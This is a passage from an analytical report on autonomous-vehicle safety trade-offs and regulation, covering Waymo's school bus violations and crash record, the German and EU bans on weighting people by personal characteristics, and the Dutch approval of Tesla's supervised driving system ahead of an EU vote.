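Waymo hasn't published how much margin its cars gave up. There may be no single number to publish, because new training data could have the same effect on people outside the cars as changing the trade-off weight for the whole fleet. An auditor could measure such a change without Waymo's help by filming the same crosswalks before and after each release and recording how far pedestrians have crossed when the car starts to move.

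Several experts who spoke to The Verge were concerned about the school bus violations partly because of this push for assertiveness. The priority-vehicle feature is similar to that push in that it also treats blocking others as something to avoid. However, nobody has shown that the push caused the violations, and Waymo says the feature existed before they began.

### The crash record

Waymo's strongest reply is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. The table gives Waymo's figures for its 270 million miles in five cities to June 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

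| Type of crash | Fewer than the human benchmark | Reduction | Implied number for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 357 | 82% | about 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% | about 3 |

Waymo counts only miles driven without a human driver, and updates its figures on the same schedule as the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It compares its crash rate with that of average human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates. It counts every crash regardless of fault, so it can't leave out crashes by deciding that its cars weren't to blame.

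The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has collaborated on Waymo's safety research. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Koopman objects that Waymo drove most of its miles with older software. The school bus incidents support his point, because Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August release, after its cars had driven 100 million miles. Even so, these objections seem unlikely to account for all of the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

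The record contains much less about school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around them than human drivers. Waymo has reviewed how often people pass buses illegally, but its recall report includes no figures. Using public figures, Koopman made a rough comparison between Waymo's 24 violations among about 200 cars in Austin, or 12%, and his estimate of about 1% for human drivers.

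That comparison is unfair to Waymo because robotaxis drive much further. NHTSA's figures of 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week imply about 1,000 miles a week per car, more than four times as far as a private car driven 12,000 miles a year. Per mile, Waymo's cars would then be about three times as likely as human drivers to pass a bus illegally, rather than twelve times. The gap would be wider if the human figure covers a full year, since Waymo's 24 violations occurred over about five months. These estimates are crude, but they suggest the opposite of Peña's claim.

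Austin's school police also found that about 98% of drivers who received one violation notice didn't receive a second. Waymo's 200 cars share their software, so the fleet should be treated as 200 cars when counting violations but as something closer to one driver when judging whether it learns from a correction.

### Why a safe fleet can keep breaking one rule

Illegal passes rarely end in a crash, so they hardly affect crash statistics. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, or about 2.5 a year nationwide. Austin records some 7,000 illegal passes. Even if those were the whole country's passes for a year, there would be one death per 2,800 passes, and 24 passes would be expected to cause less than a hundredth of a death. Waymo could have passed many more buses without any visible change in its crash record.

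Waymo could use the same arithmetic to defend its refusal to suspend service during bus hours. The district's request covered more than eight hours of each school day. If 200 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week, spread evenly across all hours, a suspension would have removed about 49,000 miles a week. Waymo averages 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, so human drivers covering those miles instead might have caused an extra injury crash every six or seven weeks. Judged only by expected harm, the suspension could have been worse than the violations.

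But Waymo had other choices, and Koopman suggested three: avoiding scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, putting safety drivers in the cars, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. The last would make passengers wait briefly and give up almost none of the fleet's safety benefit. The overall safety record is a good reason to let robotaxis operate, but it doesn't justify passing a stopped school bus, because the cars can keep that record without doing so. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each situation as a careful, competent human driver. This is stricter than comparing averages, and it seems right for a rule as clear as stopping for school buses.

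To find out how often the cars meet that standard, an auditor needs to know how many stopped buses they encountered and how many they passed. NHTSA asked Waymo for both numbers in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the software version in each incident and video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked Waymo to explain the software's decision in each case. If a company fails to answer, NHTSA can impose penalties of up to $139 million for a related series of daily violations. With that material, investigators could calculate a failure rate for each software release and check whether the software missed the bus's signals or detected them and went anyway. The public knows only about the violations that someone filmed or reported, and not how many buses Waymo's cars stopped for correctly.

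## European approval rules and Tesla's driver assistance

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, intervenes afterwards, as it did with Waymo. In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains. A public body can therefore examine a learned policy before cars that use it go on sale. For driverless cars, European law also includes an ethical constraint that this body can check.

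### The ban on weighing people

Germany amended its road traffic act in 2021 to allow driverless cars on its roads. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill, requires an accident-avoidance system that prevents and reduces harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must put protecting human life first. When the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (translated). The explanatory notes give age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples.

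According to the notes, this rule comes from the 2017 report of the ethics commission on automated driving and from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life. The drafters decided against rules for particular dilemmas because any list would have gaps. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles across the Union, contains a similar ban for unavoidable risks to human life.

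Obeying the ban can make a planner's estimate of harm less accurate. Older people tend to suffer worse injuries than younger people in the same collision. Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting either a 75-year-old, with a 0.5 probability of serious injury, or a 30-year-old, with a 0.3 probability. A planner that used these figures to minimise harm would steer towards the 30-year-old, which arguably weighs the two people by age. To comply, it needs a cruder harm formula that leaves out age, like the Munich planner's.

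The wording also leaves a gap in ordinary traffic, because it covers only unavoidable emergencies in which the car must choose between lives. It doesn't cover a car that always gives old cyclists 20 centimetres less room than young ones. Germany's approval ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), may narrow this gap. Whenever the car acts to avoid a collision, the ordinance requires it to weigh the risks to everyone it detects and to choose its braking or swerving in line with the act. Courts would have to decide whether that requirement applies when a car routinely passes a cyclist.

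The bill bans a system that *provides for* a weighting, and its notes refer to limits on "programming parameters". This wording fits a planner with a written cost function, but a developer of a learned policy could truthfully declare that nobody had programmed a weighting by age even if training had produced one. The rule's purpose suggests that it should cover both programmed and learned weightings, but given the wording, a manufacturer's denial may not rule out a learned one.

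### From application to market surveillance

A manufacturer that wants to run driverless cars in Germany applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority. The manufacturer submits a description of the system, a safety concept, an operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios. It also declares that the car meets the requirements, including the one on weighing risks. The KBA checks the documents and the technical requirements, and can hire outside experts. A separate authority approves the area where the cars may operate.

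The EU regulation follows a similar sequence. The manufacturer specifies the conditions in which the system may drive. The authority then tests the system in set scenarios and reviews how the manufacturer manages safety. After launch, the manufacturer reports on how the cars perform.

Some of the German requirements specify things that engineers decide for other planners. For example, the ordinance requires the car to assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². In the RSS example where the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², raising the front car's assumed braking from 8 to 10 m/s² lengthens the minimum gap from 25.7 to 28.5 metres.

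The bill also treats traffic law as a constraint on the software. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by driving round a crashed vehicle through the opposite lane, it must stop safely and propose the manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it. Gerdes and Thornton would have assigned a penalty to crossing the line and let the planner make the trade-off itself.

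A supervisor can be wrong, as Waymo's remote worker was about the school bus. The bill therefore requires the car to check manoeuvres the supervisor orders and to refuse any that would endanger someone. This check is useful only if the car recognises the danger the supervisor missed.

### Which step could find a forbidden weighting?

Limits on where the car may drive don't show how it treats people there. Scenario tests could reveal a forbidden weighting, but only if the authority runs the same scene with different people in it. Suppose a test requires 1.5 metres of room for a cyclist. A car that leaves 1.9 metres for a young cyclist and 1.6 for an old one passes both times, and the difference is noticed only if someone records and compares the distances.

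A review of safety management would help if the authority asked the company for attribute-swap tests. Without that request, the company can have excellent procedures for finding software faults and still never look for the kind these tests detect.

Reports after launch contain too few relevant events. Waymo's roughly nine injury crashes with cyclists, for example, are too few to break down by age. Records of near misses would supply more cases, and the German bill requires the cars' owners to store data when one occurs. The required data include speed, acceleration, position and the software version, but not the distance to other people or who they were.

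The most promising power is in the ordinance's section on market surveillance, which requires manufacturers to give the KBA access to "software and algorithms" on request. Reading a network's parameters would not reveal a rule about age, but the KBA could do its own attribute-swap tests if access includes running the network on scenes it has edited. The ordinance doesn't specify whether it does, so the KBA would be wise to insist on it.

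The KBA would also need people who can do this work. In 2021 the government expected the new duties to add about €900,000 a year to the KBA's staff costs. According to the bill's notes, authorities could not yet test every requirement, and for those they couldn't test, a manufacturer's declaration would be enough during a transitional period. That declaration may be most of the evidence that a learned policy complies with a ban on weighing people.

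The ordinance addresses one weakness of a single approval by requiring the manufacturer to get the KBA's consent before using any change made to the car after approval. Under this rule, Waymo would have needed consent for the August 2025 release that exposed its school bus fault. The KBA would still have needed a test with a stopped school bus to find the fault.

### Uncertainty left for the road

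*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the EU regulation deals with systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. It starts from three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the skill to read them, and machine learning is hard to interpret even for those who have that skill. Eriksson adds a fourth, which arises because some behaviour emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. A car's tendency to edge in front of hesitant cyclists could be an example, since it depends on how the cyclists respond.

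According to Eriksson, the regulation limits where the system may drive and tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms inside it. It also relies more on road tests and monitoring after launch, which makes testing a car harder to distinguish from putting it into use. The public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory". Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties, and that regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

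This criticism is stronger for some risks than for others. No authority can measure the rate of rare crashes before approval, so some uncertainty will remain at launch whatever the rules require. But an authority with access to the network and a few hundred edited scenes could look for a forbidden weighting before approval, without putting anyone at risk, so that check doesn't have to wait until after launch.

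Current EU rules for small series cover specific uses in limited areas. The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, assumes in its work that future EU rules for unlimited production will be similar, so this approach may soon apply to many more cars.

### Tesla's route to approval

The German and EU bans on weighing people apply to cars that drive themselves. They don't cover Tesla's supervised system, because a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The system falls under United Nations Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, along with lane-keeping and similar aids. Its end-to-end network nevertheless already steers tens of thousands of European cars and determines how much room they leave a cyclist until the driver intervenes.

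The system didn't fit Regulation 171 either. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of the evidence for its application, describes the driving network as "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which permits exemptions for new technology. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says an applicant must show at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as the existing requirements provide.

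Tesla requested five exemptions. Two allow the car to begin manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on motorways and one on other roads. A third allows it to begin a manoeuvre even if the driver has just received an attention warning. The fourth permits harder cornering, and the fifth allows the car, in certain cases, to exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

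RDW approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026, after examining it for more than a year and a half. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which RDW published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review the statistics.

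RDW's conclusion became more modest. When it announced the approval, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its later explanation, it called the system "at least as safe", which matches the legal test. Neither statement compares the system with an attentive person driving without it, which is the comparison that matters to cyclists.

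### The published safety evidence

Tesla's main collision figures come from North America. With the system on, its cars had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla says it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on where driving is easy, so Tesla describes the figures as associations, not proof of cause.

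Another reason for caution is that RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. RDW says it based its own assessment on cars driven in Europe, but there was much less European driving to study. Tesla's test fleet covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. By the rule of three, this shows only that such collisions happen less than about once in 264,000 miles. The US benchmark for major collisions mentioned earlier is one in 700,000 miles, so the European result can't rule out a rate more than twice as high. Tesla's own test drivers were also supervising the cars, and ordinary customers may pay less attention.

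RDW has since reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas driven by Dutch customers had covered a total of about 24 million kilometres, or 15 million miles, "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on what RDW counts as relevant. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.1 million miles for its supervised system. At that rate, the cars would have had about three major collisions, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 20. Dutch roads may be safer, the cars may have been lucky, or RDW may not count collisions that somebody else caused.

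Tesla also reports over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. The cars passed 99.9% of the tests on yielding to cyclists and 99.7% of the crosswalk tests. At that crosswalk rate, a car that met ten crosswalks a day would fail at about one a month. The pass rates also don't measure how close the cars came to cyclists.

Because a person supervises the car, collision rates measure the driver and the policy together. Tesla argues that this is the right way to judge the system, and that assessing only the car's manoeuvres would mischaracterise the design. That is a fair argument for road safety as a whole, but combined collision rates hide faults in the policy that an ethical audit needs to find. If drivers always take over when the car passes too close to cyclists, they prevent crashes without correcting the policy's bad trade-off weight. An auditor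 should ask how often drivers took over near a cyclist, and how close the car was when they did.

Drivers' attentiveness is disputed. Of 513 million lane changes in North America, 2.5% came within seven seconds after an attention warning. Tesla presents this as a sign that drivers are attentive. It also amounts to nearly 13 million lane changes, and the third exemption allows the car to begin a lane change despite such a warning.

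### A menu for speed

In the United States, Tesla owners can choose among five driving modes: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Just Auto reports that they range from driving below the speed limit to exceeding it aggressively. Tesla doesn't offer these modes in Europe. Claims Journal reported in June 2026 that European cars instead have "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which lets the car go above the legal limit.

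An offset is a trade-off weight that the passenger can set. The table shows its effect on a road with a 50 km/h limit if a person steps out 25 metres ahead, assuming the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s².

| Offset | Speed | Time per kilometre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 72 s | Stops 2 m short |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 65 s | Hits the person at 18 km/h |
| 50% | 75 km/h | 48 s | Hits the person at 58 km/h |

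European Teslas originally allowed an offset of up to 50%. The person who chooses it saves up to 24 seconds per kilometre, and most of the added danger falls on people outside the car who have no access to the menu. (The network may slow down near pedestrians whatever the setting, so the table describes the permitted speed and not a prediction.)

The Swedish transport agency raised its concerns with Tesla and RDW, including at a meeting on 4 June. Finland and Norway were also worried. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's reply is that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. Estonia had concerns about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains responsible.

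Assigning responsibility determines who is liable for a speeding offence, but it doesn't make the speed safer. The reply also applies better to the offset than to the fifth exemption, because under that exemption the system itself raises the maximum speed to suit the traffic, and a driver who leaves the feature on hasn't chosen any particular speed.

Tesla defends the exemption with 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. This is relevant because a car much slower than the rest can also cause crashes. But the comparison uses other drivers as the standard, so if most of them drive 60 in a 50 zone, a car driving 59 counts as appropriate. The comparison doesn't account for pedestrians on the same street, and the samples don't show how often the car exceeds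 the limit.

Under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla cut the maximum offset to 10% and tightened driver monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The offset was probably easier to challenge because it was one of the few trade-offs in the system that an outsider could read as a number on a screen, unlike the gap the car leaves beside a cyclist.

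### What RDW saw and what it published

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, has objected to the approval since April. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) says that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. Those amendments already worried ETSC because they concern hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system begins itself. ETSC is also concerned that drivers will rely too heavily on a system that still needs supervision.

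RDW wrote that "using this driver assistance system correctly" contributes to road safety. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that RDW must show both that the system improves safety and that it introduces no new risks, and that no public evidence is available for either. ETSC urged ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had answered its questions in public. Another weakness of RDW's claim is that it covers only correct use, which excludes over-reliance on the system.

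RDW replies that it did not rely solely on the manufacturer's information and that it conducted its own extensive investigation. It can't always publish the substance of that investigation because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. The table compares the information RDW says it has with what RDW and Tesla have made public.

| Evidence | Available to RDW | Available to the public |
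|---|---|---|
| Authority's own tests | Results of over 1,000 runs | Number of runs, hours and general conditions |
| European driving data | Data from 1.8 million km, with checks on collection | Tesla's summary tables and RDW's conclusion |
| Performance after launch | Monthly reports from Tesla | Total distance and the absence of "relevant incidents" |
| Speed settings | Settings and test cars | Settings, visible in any customer's car |

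RDW knew far more than the public, and its independent tests deserve some weight. But in its explanations, RDW describes tests, data and statistics, and doesn't mention examining the network, its training objective or how much room the system leaves different road users. RDW may have strong evidence that the system is safe enough without knowing how the remaining risk is divided among road users.

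Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding code, but a weaker one for withholding results. RDW could publish the median and smallest gap to cyclists at each speed setting, or the number of driver interventions per thousand passes, without helping a competitor build the network. Outsiders can measure some of this with a rented Tesla and a distance sensor, but they would need many passes, repeated after each update.

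Monitoring also becomes more complicated as the system spreads. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. When asked in July about countries that adopt its approval, RDW said it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there, ETSC reports. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat crashes involving such systems like aviation incidents and publish their findings, because a software fault affects every car that runs the software. The Waymo case supports publishing findings, because much of the public detail came from documents that American investigators released.

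### The vote in December

Approval across the EU depends on a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. The committee had been expected to vote in October. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that in late November the European Commission moved the meeting to 15 December 2026. On 5 December the vote was still pending.

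France refused the system in July, according to Loupia's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* (2026), but on 4 December its transport minister announced that it would vote in favour. The ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring and a quick response to driver feedback in France. French support matters because most of the countries that have recognised the Dutch approval are small. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval.

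A rejection would cancel the approvals already in force in the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a vote in favour would require the Commission, under Article 40 of the same law, to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171. The terms negotiated for Tesla's network, including how far above the speed limit it may drive, could then become the starting point for every carmaker's assisted driving system. ETSC objects that the committee would be making general policy in private, with no formal opportunity for outside groups to comment.
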